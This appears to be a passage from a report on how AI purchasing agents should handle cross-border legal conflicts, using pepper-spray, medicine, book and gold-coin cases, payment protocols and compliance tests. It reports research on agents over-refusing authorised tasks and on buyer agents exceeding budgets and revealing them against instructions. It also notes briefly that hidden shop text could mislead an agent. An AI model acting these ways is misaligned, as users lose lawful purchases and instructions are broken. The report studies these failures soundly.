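- Spray to Berlin: the same person, still in Dublin, has a can sent to a Berlin hotel for use during a trip and will leave it in Germany.
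- Spray carried home: the same person orders from the Berlin hotel and tells the agent that the can is going back to Dublin in a suitcase.
- Medicine: a patient in Berlin orders a small amount of a non-prescription medicine from a Dutch pharmacy. Neither Germany nor the United States has authorised it, but the order fits Germany's exception for personal imports, assuming the agent counts as the patient's tool.
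- Book: a reader in Dublin orders a guide to tarot from a bookshop in India, and the courier's route goes through Dubai.
- Gold coin: an Irish citizen who lives in Istanbul orders a newly exported Russian gold coin from a local dealer. EU sanctions prohibit EU nationals from buying such gold, even outside the EU.

The book case is based on a 2021 law in the United Arab Emirates that makes it a crime to import books about magic (Knockel, Dałek and colleagues, *Banned Books*, 2026).

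| Rule | Spray to Dublin | Spray to Berlin | Spray carried home | Medicine | Book | Gold coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | Decline | Buy | Decline | Buy | Buy | Decline |
| Seller's law | Buys (wrong) | Buys | Buys (wrong) | Buys | Buys | Buys (wrong) |
| User's home law | Declines | Declines (wrong) | Declines | Buys | Buys | Buys (wrong) |
| User's present location | Declines | Declines (wrong) | Buys (wrong) | Buys | Buys | Buys (wrong) |
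| Place of delivery | Declines | Buys | Buys (wrong) | Buys | Buys | Buys (wrong) |
| Provider's law | Buys (wrong) | Buys | Buys (wrong) | Declines (wrong) | Buys | Declines |
| Strictest-law rule | Declines | Declines (wrong) | Declines | Declines (wrong) | Declines (wrong) | Declines |
| Step-by-step rule | Declines | Buys | Declines | Buys | Buys, by another route if necessary | Declines |

"Correct" here means that the agent buys if everyone involved can do their part without breaking a law that applies to them, and declines otherwise. The step-by-step rule gets every case right because it is built on the same idea, so the table is more useful for showing how the other rules fail.

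### Why the other rules fail

The seller's law is the easiest to check because the shop often states it on the product page. But in all three cases where following it is a mistake, the user ends up with goods they are not legally allowed to have.

The provider's law has the least to do with the purchase. Following it would deny the patient in Berlin a medicine because US regulators hadn't approved it, and would give the right answer on the gold coin only because the United States also restricts Russian gold. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that most agent providers serve more than one jurisdiction. It also describes US regulation as split between 50 state legislatures and several federal agencies, so "US law" may not give a single answer.

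Following the user's home law works for the Dublin order, but it wrongly applies the Irish ban when the user is in Berlin. It can also be too lenient. If a German tourist wants pepper spray delivered to a hotel in Dublin, the agent would buy it because German law allows it. But *Non-residents shooting in Ireland*, the Irish government's guidance for visiting hunters and sport shooters, describes pepper spray as totally prohibited in Ireland.

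If the agent follows the law of the user's present location, the same order can change from illegal to legal during a flight. The user's present location is also weak evidence of where they will keep the goods.

Following the law of the place of delivery is the best single-country rule and would be a reasonable starting point for an agent that could check only one country. It fails when the user moves the goods later or when a ban applies to a person wherever they go. It also ignores transit, which does no harm in the book case, but a can on a lorry through Great Britain would enter a country where possessing it is a crime.

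All three of the strictest-law rule's mistakes are refusals of purchases it should have allowed. In the book case, neither India nor Ireland bans the book, but the UAE bans importing it. It is unclear whether a sealed parcel that only changes planes in Dubai counts as an import. An agent following the step-by-step rule doesn't need to settle this if another courier avoids Dubai for a few euros more.

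### The Dublin order

The German shop may sell the can of pepper spray, and the parcel needs no export licence within the EU, but the can becomes illegal when it reaches Ireland. gov.ie's *Firearms*, a page of official answers to common questions, states that "importation or possession" of pepper spray is illegal. The Firearms Act is less absolute, since a person could in theory apply for a certificate, but the guidance for visitors adds that the authorities do not grant certificates for pepper spray. The agent should therefore decline the order before accepting the shop's terms.

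If the user wants the can for a trip to Berlin, the agent can have it sent to the hotel, but it should warn the user not to bring the can back to Ireland. It doesn't have to refuse just because the user could ignore the warning, any more than a shop in Berlin has to refuse every Irish tourist. But if the user has said they plan to take the can home to Dublin, the agent should decline.

### Does declining satisfy every law?

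A ban prohibits an act, so a person normally can't break it by doing nothing. Germany allows the sale of the can, but it doesn't require anyone in Dublin to buy one. An agent that declines the order therefore satisfies both countries' laws. Two countries' laws contradict each other only when one requires what the other prohibits, and laws about shopping rarely require anyone to buy anything.

The U.S. Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction in *Hartford Fire Ins. Co. v. California* (1993). London reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies, faced US claims that they had conspired to limit the cover available in America, and they pointed out that their conduct was legal in Britain. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* explains that the five-justice majority would consider dismissing such a case out of respect for foreign law only if that law required the conduct.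 British law did not require it, so there was no true conflict.

The four dissenting justices wanted to give more weight to Britain's own system for regulating these companies. Their concern applies to an agent too, because a country that permits something has often thought about it, as Germany did when it set rules for irritant sprays. An agent that declines the purchase complies with both states' laws, but it gives no effect to Germany's decision to let people there have these sprays.

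A later American case shows the limits of telling someone to avoid a conflict by not acting. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), a woman who was badly injured by a generic painkiller won damages under state law, although federal law prevented the manufacturer from changing the drug or its label. An appeals court found no conflict between the laws because the company could have stopped selling the drug. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a company trying to obey both laws "is not required to cease acting altogether in order to avoid liability" (quoted in JD Supra's *Supreme Court Rejects ‘Stop-Selling’ Argument in Conflict Preemption Cases*).

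The comparison isn't exact, because *Bartlett* concerned federal and state law, and federal law prevails in a conflict, whereas neither Irish nor German law outranks the other. Losing a €20 order also costs less than withdrawing a drug. But if stopping always counted as an easy way to comply with both laws, two laws could hardly ever conflict, however much lawful trade they prevented. Declining the order protects the user and the provider from punishment, but the user still loses the purchase.

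### When declining can itself be unlawful

The clearest exception is the EU's Blocking Statute, which can make it unlawful to refuse an order because of US sanctions. Under the CJEU's ruling in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021), a court has to weigh the company's potential losses, which in that case could reach half of the group's turnover. No shopping agent can weigh those losses at checkout, so a provider with an Irish subsidiary needs its lawyers to decide in advance how the agent will handle orders for goods under US sanctions, such as Cuban rum.

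A badly chosen rule could also lead to discrimination. If an agent in Munich refused to buy spray for an Irishwoman because she was Irish, but bought it for her German neighbour, she could argue that the provider was discriminating against her. The step-by-step rule mostly avoids this, because nationality matters only if a law makes it relevant, as the EU's sanctions do for the gold coin.

The agent can decline the purchase before it accepts the shop's terms, but afterwards the user may owe the price. If the agent learns of the ban an hour after ordering, it should tell the user at once and offer to cancel before the shop ships the goods.

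Sometimes two states' laws conflict, but an agent can obey both by refusing to make the purchase. Under the American shield laws, for example, an agent that declines to order abortion pills probably breaks neither New York's law nor Louisiana's. Refusing still isn't neutral, because it produces the result that Louisiana wants and New York has tried to prevent.

### How much do agents over-refuse?

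*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of tool-using agents, counts refusals of legitimate and safe requests as over-refusals, but not refusals that a policy or approval requirement warrants. This distinction works well if the policy is sound. Under a strictest-law policy, though, turning down the woman in Munich would count as a justified refusal because the agent followed its instructions. A provider should therefore measure over-refusal against the laws that apply to the purchase rather than against its own policy.

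No large public test covers cross-border shopping, but research on other tasks suggests that agents already lean heavily towards caution. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 sets of related tasks, each including one that looked risky but was authorised and a similar one that looked routine but was unauthorised. GPT-5.5 handled 99.5% of the routine-looking unauthorised tasks safely but completed only 28.7% of the risky-looking authorised ones. For 16 of the 17 systems tested, the most common failure within a set was to handle the unauthorised task correctly and fail the authorised one.

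Not all of those failures were refusals, because an agent can also fail through lack of skill, and AI companies have since released newer models. Still, the results show that safety doesn't require so much caution. Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.5's safety score of 99.5% and completed 58.7% of the authorised tasks. A version of Qwen with its safety training removed completed 90.2%, but its safety score fell to 66.4%. Yang and colleagues also trained a small add-on that checked an agent's reasoning against what the agent had learned during the task. On average, this raised completion of the authorised tasks by 18.2 percentage points and safety on the unauthorised ones by 5.4. Better use of the facts improved both results, which supports a rule based on the actual steps of a purchase.

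Refusing too often may also make an agent more likely to refuse again. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) placed examples of refusals in models' conversation history and then gave them legitimate tasks. Llama-3.1-8B refused none of the tasks without these examples and 14.8% after 20 of them. The effect varied a lot, and one Qwen model stayed below 1%. These models are fairly small and the tasks didn't involve shopping, but a strictest-law agent that had just refused to buy a medicine and a book might be more likely to refuse to buy the boots.

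### Should the strictest law apply everywhere?

The best argument for the strictest-law rule is that placing an unlawful order is a more serious mistake than refusing a lawful one. If the agent refuses a lawful order, the user can usually place it by hand, but a user who receives pepper spray in Dublin could go to prison.

The strictest-law rule is also simpler. The agent needs only a list of banned goods for each country, while the step-by-step rule requires several legal judgements, each of which may be wrong. If an agent got each of six judgements right 98% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get all six right only about 89% of the time. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) considers dividing the work among AI agents, with one finding the right court and another the applicable law, but points out that each would still have to interpret ambiguous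 rules correctly. Mastercard's rule on illegal sales also seems to favour caution.

The main argument against the rule is that it spreads one state's censorship to people in other states. Amazon's experience shows how this can happen even when a company filters by destination. Knockel and colleagues found 17,842 products that Amazon's US site would not ship to particular places, even though a seller had them in stock and was willing to send them. Some were electronics or car seats, but books were the largest category.

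The researchers then tested 1,000 of these products against all 239 countries and regions that Amazon ships to. The results suggested that Amazon simplified its work by sorting places into three groups, each with its own blocklist. Saudi Arabia and Qatar shared a list with 11 others, including Zambia, Papua New Guinea and Seychelles. Knockel and colleagues leave lawyers to determine whether each country's law requires these restrictions. If Zambia's doesn't, readers there may be unable to buy some books because another country bans them, as would happen under the strictest-law rule.

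The filters also seemed to rely on keywords. Amazon blocked Nietzsche's *The Gay Science*, apparently for the word "gay", and books about Oracle's database software, perhaps because the word "oracle" also appears in books about fortune-telling. The study cites earlier research which found that Apple applied mainland Chinese censorship to product engravings outside the mainland, and that Microsoft's Bing left politically sensitive Chinese names out of search suggestions worldwide.

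A purchasing agent could make this worse, because it may involve more countries in an order than a human shopper would. Each courier hub, bank or data centre in a new country would add that country's bans. A country with a busy airport could then influence what people on other continents read, even if none of its laws were about those people.

For books and most other goods, the argument against the strictest-law rule is stronger, because the user can avoid the transit country and neither the country of sale nor the country of delivery bans the goods. The rule is easier to justify for goods that can kill someone. A provider could reasonably decide that its agent will not buy any weapons, even for the woman in Munich. But this would be the provider's own policy, and the agent should tell her so instead of saying that the law prohibits the purchase.

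### What if the law is unclear?

An agent often can't be certain whether a ban covers a particular product. In Ireland, for example, there is an argument that dog repellent isn't a "weapon". The agent should still decline to buy it, because the Irish government's guidance makes no exception for animal sprays and the possible penalty is severe.

In less obvious cases, the agent can weigh the expected benefit of buying against the expected harm. Let p be the probability that the purchase is illegal, B the benefit to the user if it is legal, and H the harm if it is not. Buying makes sense only if (1 − p) × B is greater than p × H, which means p must be below B / (B + H). If H is 99 times B, the agent should buy only if the chance of illegality is below 1%. If H and B are equal, as they might be for a cheese that customs would throw away, the limit is 50%.

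Nobody can measure B and H precisely, but the formula shows why one level of caution doesn't suit every product. H has to include harm to the user and other people, not just to the provider. Otherwise, a company that earns commissions could set H too low for its own benefit. The value of p should not include the chance of getting caught.

If it is truly unclear whether a purchase is legal and the likely harm is small, the agent can explain the problem and let the user decide. If the user could go to prison, the agent should decline the purchase and suggest asking the authority that enforces the rule, such as the Irish police for a firearm. If officials tolerate an illegal import, as they do with some unapproved medicines in the United States, the agent should tell the user that the import is illegal but tolerated.

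### When should the agent ask the user?

The agent can ask the user for facts it lacks, such as where the can will go after the trip, whether the user is over 18 or holds a licence, and how many months a supply of medicine will last. "Is this legal in Ireland?" is a poor question because the user usually can't answer it. Kolt and colleagues treat asking for clarification where necessary as part of acting within a user's authority, and they suggest measuring how often assistants ask.

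An agent should ask a question only if the answer could change the result. It doesn't need the Dublin user's age, because Ireland bans the spray for adults too. It would need a customer's nationality before buying Russian gold, because sanctions may depend on it, but it shouldn't ask every customer. If the agent asks about everything, users will start approving questions without reading them, and the provider will collect personal information it doesn't need.

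The agent should avoid questions that reveal which answer will get the order through. "Where will you take the can after your trip?" is more likely to get an honest answer than "You'll leave the can in Germany, won't you?", which invites a yes. The agent can normally accept what the user tells it, as a shop would, but not if the user wrote ten minutes earlier that the can was for walking home in Dublin.

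The agent should ask the user before it accepts the shop's terms. If the user doesn't reply, it may leave the can in the basket, because losing a discount is better than guessing about a firearm.

### What should a refusal tell the user?

Amazon's site often used to describe restricted products as temporarily out of stock, a practice to avoid. A customer might have kept checking for a book that Amazon did not intend to send. A purchasing agent that received this message would probably look for the book at another shop, without learning that there might be a legal problem.

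Amazon has since improved its notices. Knockel and colleagues reported their findings to the company in October 2024 and tested the products again in the summer of 2025. By then, Amazon used "temporarily out of stock" only for products that were out of stock. Restricted products had a notice that Amazon could not ship them to the chosen location, but the same notice appeared on censored books and unapproved phones. About 11% of a sample of products with that notice still appeared to be restricted by mistake. The researchers can't prove that their report caused the changes. Users can challenge a wrong refusal more easily if they know the reason.

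For the Dublin order, the agent could write: "I haven't ordered the pepper spray or charged your card. German shops can sell it, but importing or possessing it is illegal in Ireland under the Firearms Act. I can look for a personal alarm instead." This tells the user which country's law applies, that there was no charge, and what they could buy instead. If the agent is less certain, it should say so. If the reason is the provider's policy, the shop's delivery limits or a failed payment, the agent should give that reason and not mention a ban.

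Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and disclosure in shopping agents. An agent needs both when it refuses a purchase, because the user may have no other source for the claim that the item is banned. The message also shouldn't treat the user as a suspect. Many people want pepper spray because they are afraid. Her.ie reported in 2024 that Senator Sharon Keogan wanted it to be available in Ireland because women don't feel safe on the streets.

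The Blocking Statute makes it harder for the agent to explain a refusal honestly, because mentioning US sanctions could create evidence against an EU company. The agent could say only that it can't place the order. It should not deceive the customer with an invented reason, such as that the shop has run out of rum. The provider should be ready to explain the refusal to a court.

### Requests to disguise the destination

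Some users will look for a way around a refusal. The Dublin user might ask the agent to send the can to a forwarding company in Munich, have the shop label it as deodorant, or describe the delivery as a gift to a friend.

A forwarding address isn't suspicious in itself. People use one, for example, to buy boots from a shop that doesn't deliver to Ireland, and the agent can help with that if the forwarding company and the shop allow it. But the agent has to apply the rule to the place where the goods will end up. The can will still end up in Dublin, so the answer doesn't change.

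The agent should refuse to request a false label, even for legal goods, because the label is meant to deceive the carrier or customs officers. For example, it should refuse if a user wants a US shop to mark new boots as a gift to avoid import duty. Plain packaging is fine because it hides a private purchase from the neighbours without making a false statement.

The friend in Munich is the hardest case. If the friend wants a can for use in Germany, the order is a lawful gift. But if the user asked for delivery to Dublin a minute ago and now wants the same can sent to "a friend", the agent has good reason to ask who will keep it. A clear and believable answer that the friend will keep it should be enough for the agent to place the order. If the user says the friend is bringing it over at Christmas, the agent should decline, because the can is still going to Dublin.

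## How could the rule be written into an agent?

Before an agent can follow the step-by-step rule, a developer has to turn it into a procedure that software can repeat for every order. The procedure has to finish before the agent accepts the shop's terms. It could look like this:

1. Collect the facts: the item and quantity, the seller's country, the delivery address, the place where the goods will end up, the country where the user lives, and the parcel's route if the carrier publishes it. Record a missing fact as unknown.
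2. Classify the item by the features that the relevant laws use.
3. List every act in the purchase, from the sale to the eventual use of the goods. Give each act a place, a responsible person and an expected date.
4. For each act, find the laws whose own terms cover that act, by that person, in that place.
5. Look up the bans in force on the expected date, then the exceptions. Mark the act as lawful, unlawful or unclear.
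6. If every act is lawful, buy. If one is unlawful, look for a lawful alternative, such as another courier route, and refuse if there is none. If one is unclear, ask whoever can supply the missing fact, then go back to point 2. If nobody can supply it, refuse when the possible offence is serious, and otherwise compare the expected benefit with the expected harm.
7. Record the facts, the laws and the result, and tell the user the reason.

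For the Dublin order, the agent would mark the sale as lawful at point 5, but the import and possession as unlawful. Another courier route wouldn't help because the can would still end up in Dublin, so the agent would refuse the order. If the agent changes the shop or address after an order passes the check, it has to run the check again.

### What is the item?

Shops write listings to sell goods, and may leave out details that a law depends on. One shop might call a can of pepper spray *Tierabwehrspray*, another "trail safety spray", and a third might include it in a hiking set with a whistle and a torch. A filter for the words "pepper spray" would miss all three, and might stop an order for a cooking spray with pepper in it. Amazon seems to have made this kind of mistake when it blocked database manuals over the word "oracle".

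Having the agent look for the features that the laws mention is safer. For the can, these include the irritant, the maker's intended target and any German test mark. A language model can usually read such details from a description or a photo of the label, in German as well as English, but it can also fill a gap with a plausible guess. The developer could therefore require it to quote the words in the listing that support each feature, and to mark the feature as unknown if it finds none.

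An agent can't rely on customs codes alone to identify illegal goods. Most countries use the same first six digits, but the codes exist mainly for tariffs and statistics, and one code often covers both legal and illegal goods. The EU's Anti-Torture Regulation, for example, lists irritant sprays under codes that also cover spray guns, air pistols and truncheons. It puts "ex" in front of such a code to show that only some of the goods under it need a licence. An agent that matched the code alone would treat a paint sprayer as a weapon. A parcel from Germany to Ireland also needs no customs declaration, so the shop may never have looked up a code for the can.

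### Where, when and for whom?

The delivery address is usually the most reliable location, because the user won't get the parcel if the address is wrong. Its main weakness is that the goods may be sent on from there. Even so, neither a phone's location nor an IP address should override a delivery address the user has confirmed.

Even a correct country code can be too coarse, so the agent also needs the region or postcode. The code GB includes Northern Ireland, where many EU rules on goods still apply, and the code US doesn't identify the state, although states have different rules on pepper spray.

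Nationality and immigration status are more private. When a law makes one of them relevant, the provider can pass on only the answer needed for the check, such as "EU national: yes", without the user's passport details.

The date matters because the acts in one purchase happen on different days. If a new import ban starts on Friday, goods sold legally on Wednesday may be illegal to import when they arrive. The rules database needs a start date and an end date for each ban, and the agent should check the import against the bans in force on the expected arrival date. The database also needs the date someone last checked each entry against the official text. If that was too long ago, the agent should treat the entry as unclear.

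### Turning statutes into tables

Writing legislation in a form that a computer can run is often called "rules as code". In 1986, researchers at Imperial College London published an early example, a large part of the British Nationality Act written as a logic program. France has used the open-source system OpenFisca to model taxes and benefits since 2011. Researchers at Inria, a French computer science institute, later designed Catala, a programming language in which a programmer writes a general rule and its exceptions separately, much as they appear in a statute. When they used it to encode France's family benefits, they found an error in the government's calculator.

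Tables for the pepper spray could begin like this:

| Act and place | What the ban covers | Exception | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import into Ireland | Weapon designed to discharge a noxious liquid or gas | Import licence | Firearms Act 1925, section 17 |
| Possession in Ireland | The same | Firearm certificate | Firearms Act 1925, section 2 |
| Possession in Germany | Irritant spray meant for use against people | Official test mark | Weapons Act |
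| Possession in Great Britain | Weapon designed to discharge a noxious liquid or gas | Official authority | Firearms Act 1968, section 5 |

The last two columns are fairly easy to fill in. The second is harder because somebody has to decide whether a dog repellent is a "weapon", and that decision then applies to every customer. The German and Irish entries also divide sprays differently, so a single worldwide label such as "self-defence product" would not work for both.

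Programmers can disagree even about a rule that looks purely numerical. In an experiment published in 2013, Lisa Shay and colleagues gave 52 programmers the speed limits and a car's recorded speeds for an hour-long commute, and asked each to write a program that issued speeding tickets. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every reading above the limit. The speed limit was clear, but the programmers had to decide how long a driver had to exceed it before committing a second offence.

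This method suits benefits laws better than bans on goods, because benefits laws consist mostly of amounts, ages and dates. For bans, a provider could encode the clear parts, such as licences and age limits, and have a lawyer record how to treat each term that is open to interpretation, with a reason and a link to the statute. A table can then give the same answer every time, but the answer may be wrong if the lawyer misread the statute.

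### Where should the check run?

A developer could train the model to follow the rule or write the rule into its system prompt, the standing instructions given to it before the user's request. The model can handle vague listings and infer that a "gift for a friend" is probably going to Dublin. But its training data won't include laws passed after a certain date, no prompt can hold every country's bans, and a persistent user may talk it into an exception. A shop could also tell agents, in text hidden on its page, that the spray is legal throughout Europe.

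The second option is a rules engine, an ordinary program outside the model that looks up the bans and returns the same result for the same facts. Kolt and colleagues suggest combining the two, with a legal database that the system consults as it works and rules about jurisdiction in the system prompt and the surrounding software. Engineers are already developing languages for such limits. *Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization* (Zhu, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent agree to limits written in Rego, a language for access policies, and that software check those limits as the agent acts. A server that refuses a request could send back the rule the agent has to satisfy. That would help an honest agent choose a different product, but it could also show a badly trained one that giving a Munich address would get the same can approved.

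*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design. Each agent would be registered as a legal object tied to an identifiable person or company, and each of its acts would be checked against the law in force at that moment. The paper argues that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not under what legal authority it acted. This criticism is fair, since a valid card token doesn't show whether a purchase complies with the Firearms Act. A provider can build a simpler rules engine now, but this design needs an independent registry, and the paper lists testing the design in practice among the open questions.

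If the model supplies the facts, however, its mistakes can lead the engine to the wrong decision. For example, the engine will approve the can if the model labels it "hiking accessory". One safeguard is to have a second program classify the original listing without seeing the model's answer, and to treat the classification as unclear if the two disagree. The engine should also control the payment, so that the agent can't place an order without its approval.

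The third option is to rely on the shop or the card network. The network usually has no data on the item being bought. The shop knows the item and the delivery address, and some standards let it give a reason for refusing an order. But it doesn't know that a can delivered to a Berlin hotel will be taken home to Dublin, and it has no financial reason to ask. The agent should treat a shop's refusal as a useful warning, but it should not assume a purchase is legal because the shop accepted the order.

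Ideally, the model reads the listing and talks to the user, and the engine makes the final decision. When a rule changes, the provider can then edit a table instead of retraining the model.

### A worked example of the threshold

When a minor legal question stays unclear, the agent can use the formula from the previous section and buy only if the expected harm, pH, is less than the expected benefit, (1 − p)B.

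Suppose the Dublin user wants a cheese from a shop whose listing says only "ships from the UK". Ireland generally stops cheese posted to private buyers from Great Britain, but not from Northern Ireland. Let the benefit B be €10 and the harm H be €30, which covers the lost cheese, the postage and the trouble. The limit is 10 / (10 + 30), or 25%. If the agent puts the chance of dispatch from Great Britain at 10%, the expected benefit is €9 and the expected harm is €3, so it can buy. At 40%, the figures are €6 and €12, so it should not buy.

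The agent can use the same numbers to decide when a question is worth asking. At 10%, buying without asking has an expected value of €9 − €3 = €6. If the agent first asks the shop where it will send the cheese from, and buys only if the answer is Northern Ireland, the expected value rises to €9, so the answer is worth up to €3 in time and trouble. At 40%, the agent would otherwise buy nothing, so the answer is worth up to €6. In general, a reliable answer is worth the smaller of pH and (1 − p)B. It is worth most at the 25% limit, where both equal €7.50, so the agent should save its questions for cases near that limit.

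Weighing the harm of an illegal purchase against the benefit of a lawful one works badly for serious crimes. If a provider valued the harm of an illegal weapon at €50,000 and the benefit of a lawful one at €20, the agent could buy a weapon if the chance that it was illegal was no more than about 0.04%. No language model can reliably tell a 0.04% chance from a 0.4% chance. Even if one could, an agent that placed a million orders at that limit would buy about 400 illegal weapons. A user could also raise the limit by insisting that the item is worth €1,000 to them.

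The developer should make such offences a hard limit that neither the user nor the formula can change. Where possession could be a serious offence, the engine should approve the purchase only if its tables clearly permit it or the user proves that an exception applies, for example with a firearm certificate. This limit should depend on the offence and the place, not just the product's name, because otherwise the agent would also turn away the Irishwoman in Munich.

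### What does the user sign?

If the check succeeds, the shop and the payment companies still need evidence that the user authorised the order. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide this evidence. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds of purchase mandate in version 0.2. A checkout mandate goes to the shop and covers the goods, while a payment mandate goes to the payment companies and covers the money.

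A user who is present approves the finished basket on a screen controlled by ordinary software rather than a language model. A user who wants the agent to buy later signs an "open" mandate with limits. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs a "closed" mandate for that exact basket, and the shop's software compares the two mandates. All of these checks have to run in ordinary code, and the protocol treats the agent as a possible attacker.

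AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two limits, a list of permitted merchants and a list of permitted items. Its *Payment Mandate* defines eight, including limits on the payee, the amount, the total budget and the payment date. None of the ten restricts where the goods may go or records a legal basis for the purchase.

A developer can still make some use of the item list, which names acceptable products by ID number. The agent could check the law before drafting the list and leave out anything the user can't lawfully receive. But a list drafted for a Berlin hotel would still be valid if the agent later entered the Dublin address.

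Mastercard's equivalent has three signed layers. The first connects the user to a card, the second contains the user's instructions, and the third records what the agent did with them. According to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), software enforces limits on the amount, payee and merchant, while details such as a product's name and colour are only for information. An instruction for later purchases can last from 24 hours to 30 days, so a ban could start after the user signs and before the agent buys. The agent therefore has to run the legal check when it buys, even if it also ran the check when the user signed. The specification is a draft and does not cover regulatory compliance.

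*Mastercard Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent*, Legal Context Protocol's proposal for adding legal terms to agent purchases, lists "geographic scope" among the limits that Mastercard's format already supports. Mastercard's own description doesn't mention this limit, and neither does *Verifiable Intent* (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026), which lists the existing limits before proposing a new group. Legal Context Protocol also suggests adding users' preferences about jurisdiction, but a preference can't lift the Irish ban.

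The other two protocols mainly handle the order itself. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. In the launch version, the shop received a delivery address, and the payment permission had a maximum amount, a merchant and an expiry time. It had no field for permitted destinations or legal basis. OpenAI and Stripe have since revised the protocol.

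The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) sets a common format for baskets, addresses and orders, and works with AP2. An example in Google's *Native checkout REST API implementation* includes the region and country of the delivery address. When a shop uses both protocols, the signed checkout mandate must contain UCP's full checkout response. The mandate can therefore record Ireland as the can's destination, but it contains no rule against sending it there.

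The closest thing UCP has to a destination restriction is an error code, "address_undeliverable". Google tells shops to use it with a pointer to the destination or restricted item that caused the problem. The code doesn't distinguish a legal ban from the shop's own delivery limits. UCP's *Checkout Capability* also lets a shop require the buyer's authorisation before it accepts an order, which fits cases where the agent ought to ask first.

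### What could a legal field contain?

Developers can add their own limits to AP2 if they specify a unique name, a data format and a method for checking the limit. Two additions would help here. One would be a list of permitted destinations that the user signs. The other would be a record of the legal check that the agent provider signs. For the same can of spray, they might contain the following:

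| Field | Delivery to the Dublin flat | Delivery to the Berlin hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Pepper spray labelled for animals | Pepper spray labelled for animals |
| Permitted destination | None | Germany |
| Final destination | Ireland | Germany, according to the user |
| Laws checked | Irish Firearms Act, sections 2 and 17 | German Weapons Act |
| Reason | No import licence or firearm certificate | Animal sprays fall outside the weapons definition |
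| Date of check | Day of the order | Day of the order |
| Result | Refuse | Buy |

The agent would never send the Dublin version to a shop, because it would not place an order. The provider would keep that version as the record of the refusal. The agent would send the Berlin version with the order, and if it later entered the Dublin address, the shop's software would find that Ireland was not on the list.

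The destination is much easier to enforce than the legal basis, because any shop can compare a country code with a list. A German hunting shop can't tell whether the provider has read the Firearms Act correctly, even from a signed statement, because a signature proves only who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. The record would still be useful after a mistake, because it would show which law the provider had checked and which it had missed.

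AP2 lets an agent show a shop only the parts of a mandate that the shop needs, so the shop could check the destination without learning about the user's travel plans.

An outside body could make the legal record more trustworthy. Borthwick and Msebenzi's new group of limits would cover conditions outside the transaction, such as whether a stock exchange is open. An independent party would sign a statement that the condition holds, and the purchase would stop if it didn't. They suggest the name "regulatory_status" for one of these limits but don't define it. A customs authority or a legal publisher could in theory sign such a statement about irritant sprays in Ireland. A later version of the draft, on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), would let other mandate formats use the same group of limits. The draft is an individual proposal that the IETF has not adopted as a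 standard.

A new field could also cause trouble until most shops support it. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires a shop to treat any limit it doesn't recognise as failed. This is safe, but if a provider added a destination limit today, many shops would reject lawful orders for boots. The shop may then ask the user to approve the purchase directly. That would be harmless for boots, but it would let the Dublin user approve pepper spray that the agent should have refused, so the provider's own engine has to block that order before the approval screen appears.

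Common standards would reduce this problem. On 28 April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group best known for its login standards, announced that it would develop specifications for agent purchases, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. A destination limit would be a small addition to those specifications, since shops already collect the delivery address.

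## How could the agent's behaviour be tested and audited?

A provider that builds a legal check into its agent still has to test whether the check works. No published experiment seems to have done this for cross-border shopping, for example by asking agents to send the same pepper spray to Berlin and then to Dublin. The closest evidence comes from experiments on whether agents keep to a budget, follow EU law in office tasks or notice an obscure ban.

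### Do agents overspend 10% of the time?

The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that shopping agents buying a phone paid substantially more than the user's maximum budget 10% of the time. The firm doesn't name the study, but the most likely source is *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), because its experiment found the same three problems: agents exceeded the budget, revealed it to the seller despite instructions not to, and sometimes paid more than the retail price.

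In the experiment, nine language models took turns as buying and selling agents, negotiating the prices of 50 real cars, homes and electronic devices. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost, and was told to accept a deal only if it was within budget.

GPT-4o-mini broke that instruction in 0.36% of cases, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, broke it in 11.76%. The simple average across the nine models is about 3.7%. The study's text gives a rate above 10% for GPT-3.5, but its table gives 6.25%. The 10% figure therefore describes the weakest model better than it describes shopping agents in general. All nine models are also now old.

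Buyer agents overspent only when their budget was below the retail price, where they often couldn't complete the task without breaking the limit. A ban creates the same conflict, since an agent asked to send pepper spray to a flat in Dublin can't do so lawfully. A test of legal compliance therefore needs many orders that the agent can't lawfully complete.

### Tests of legal behaviour

In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents break EU law when nobody asks them to. They wrote 60 innocent requests to an AI assistant at an organisation in the EU, then reworded them to make 600. The topics included data protection, copyright, discrimination and consumer protection. The assistant could carry out each request lawfully or unlawfully. Seven models each handled every request ten times, and software compared their actions with a list of breaches.

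Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, acting lawfully in 55.3% of runs, and Qwen3 14B did worst, with 38.1%. Adding the text of the relevant EU law to Gemini's instructions made almost no difference. This supports using a separate rules engine, though the result comes from one model that Google has since replaced. None of the tasks involved choosing between countries' laws. The scoring also left out runs in which a model didn't take the action under test, so a model could refuse many lawful requests without losing points.

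Tests closer to shopping tend not to specify a country. *Risky-Bench* (2026) includes a rule that an agent must not help users find, buy or transport items "explicitly prohibited by law", such as drugs, firearms and protected wildlife. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, labels a request as law infringement if it involves, for example, buying prescription drugs illegally or getting around a geographical restriction. Neither the rule nor the label specifies whose law applies, so pepper spray could count as legal or illegal under either one, depending on the country.

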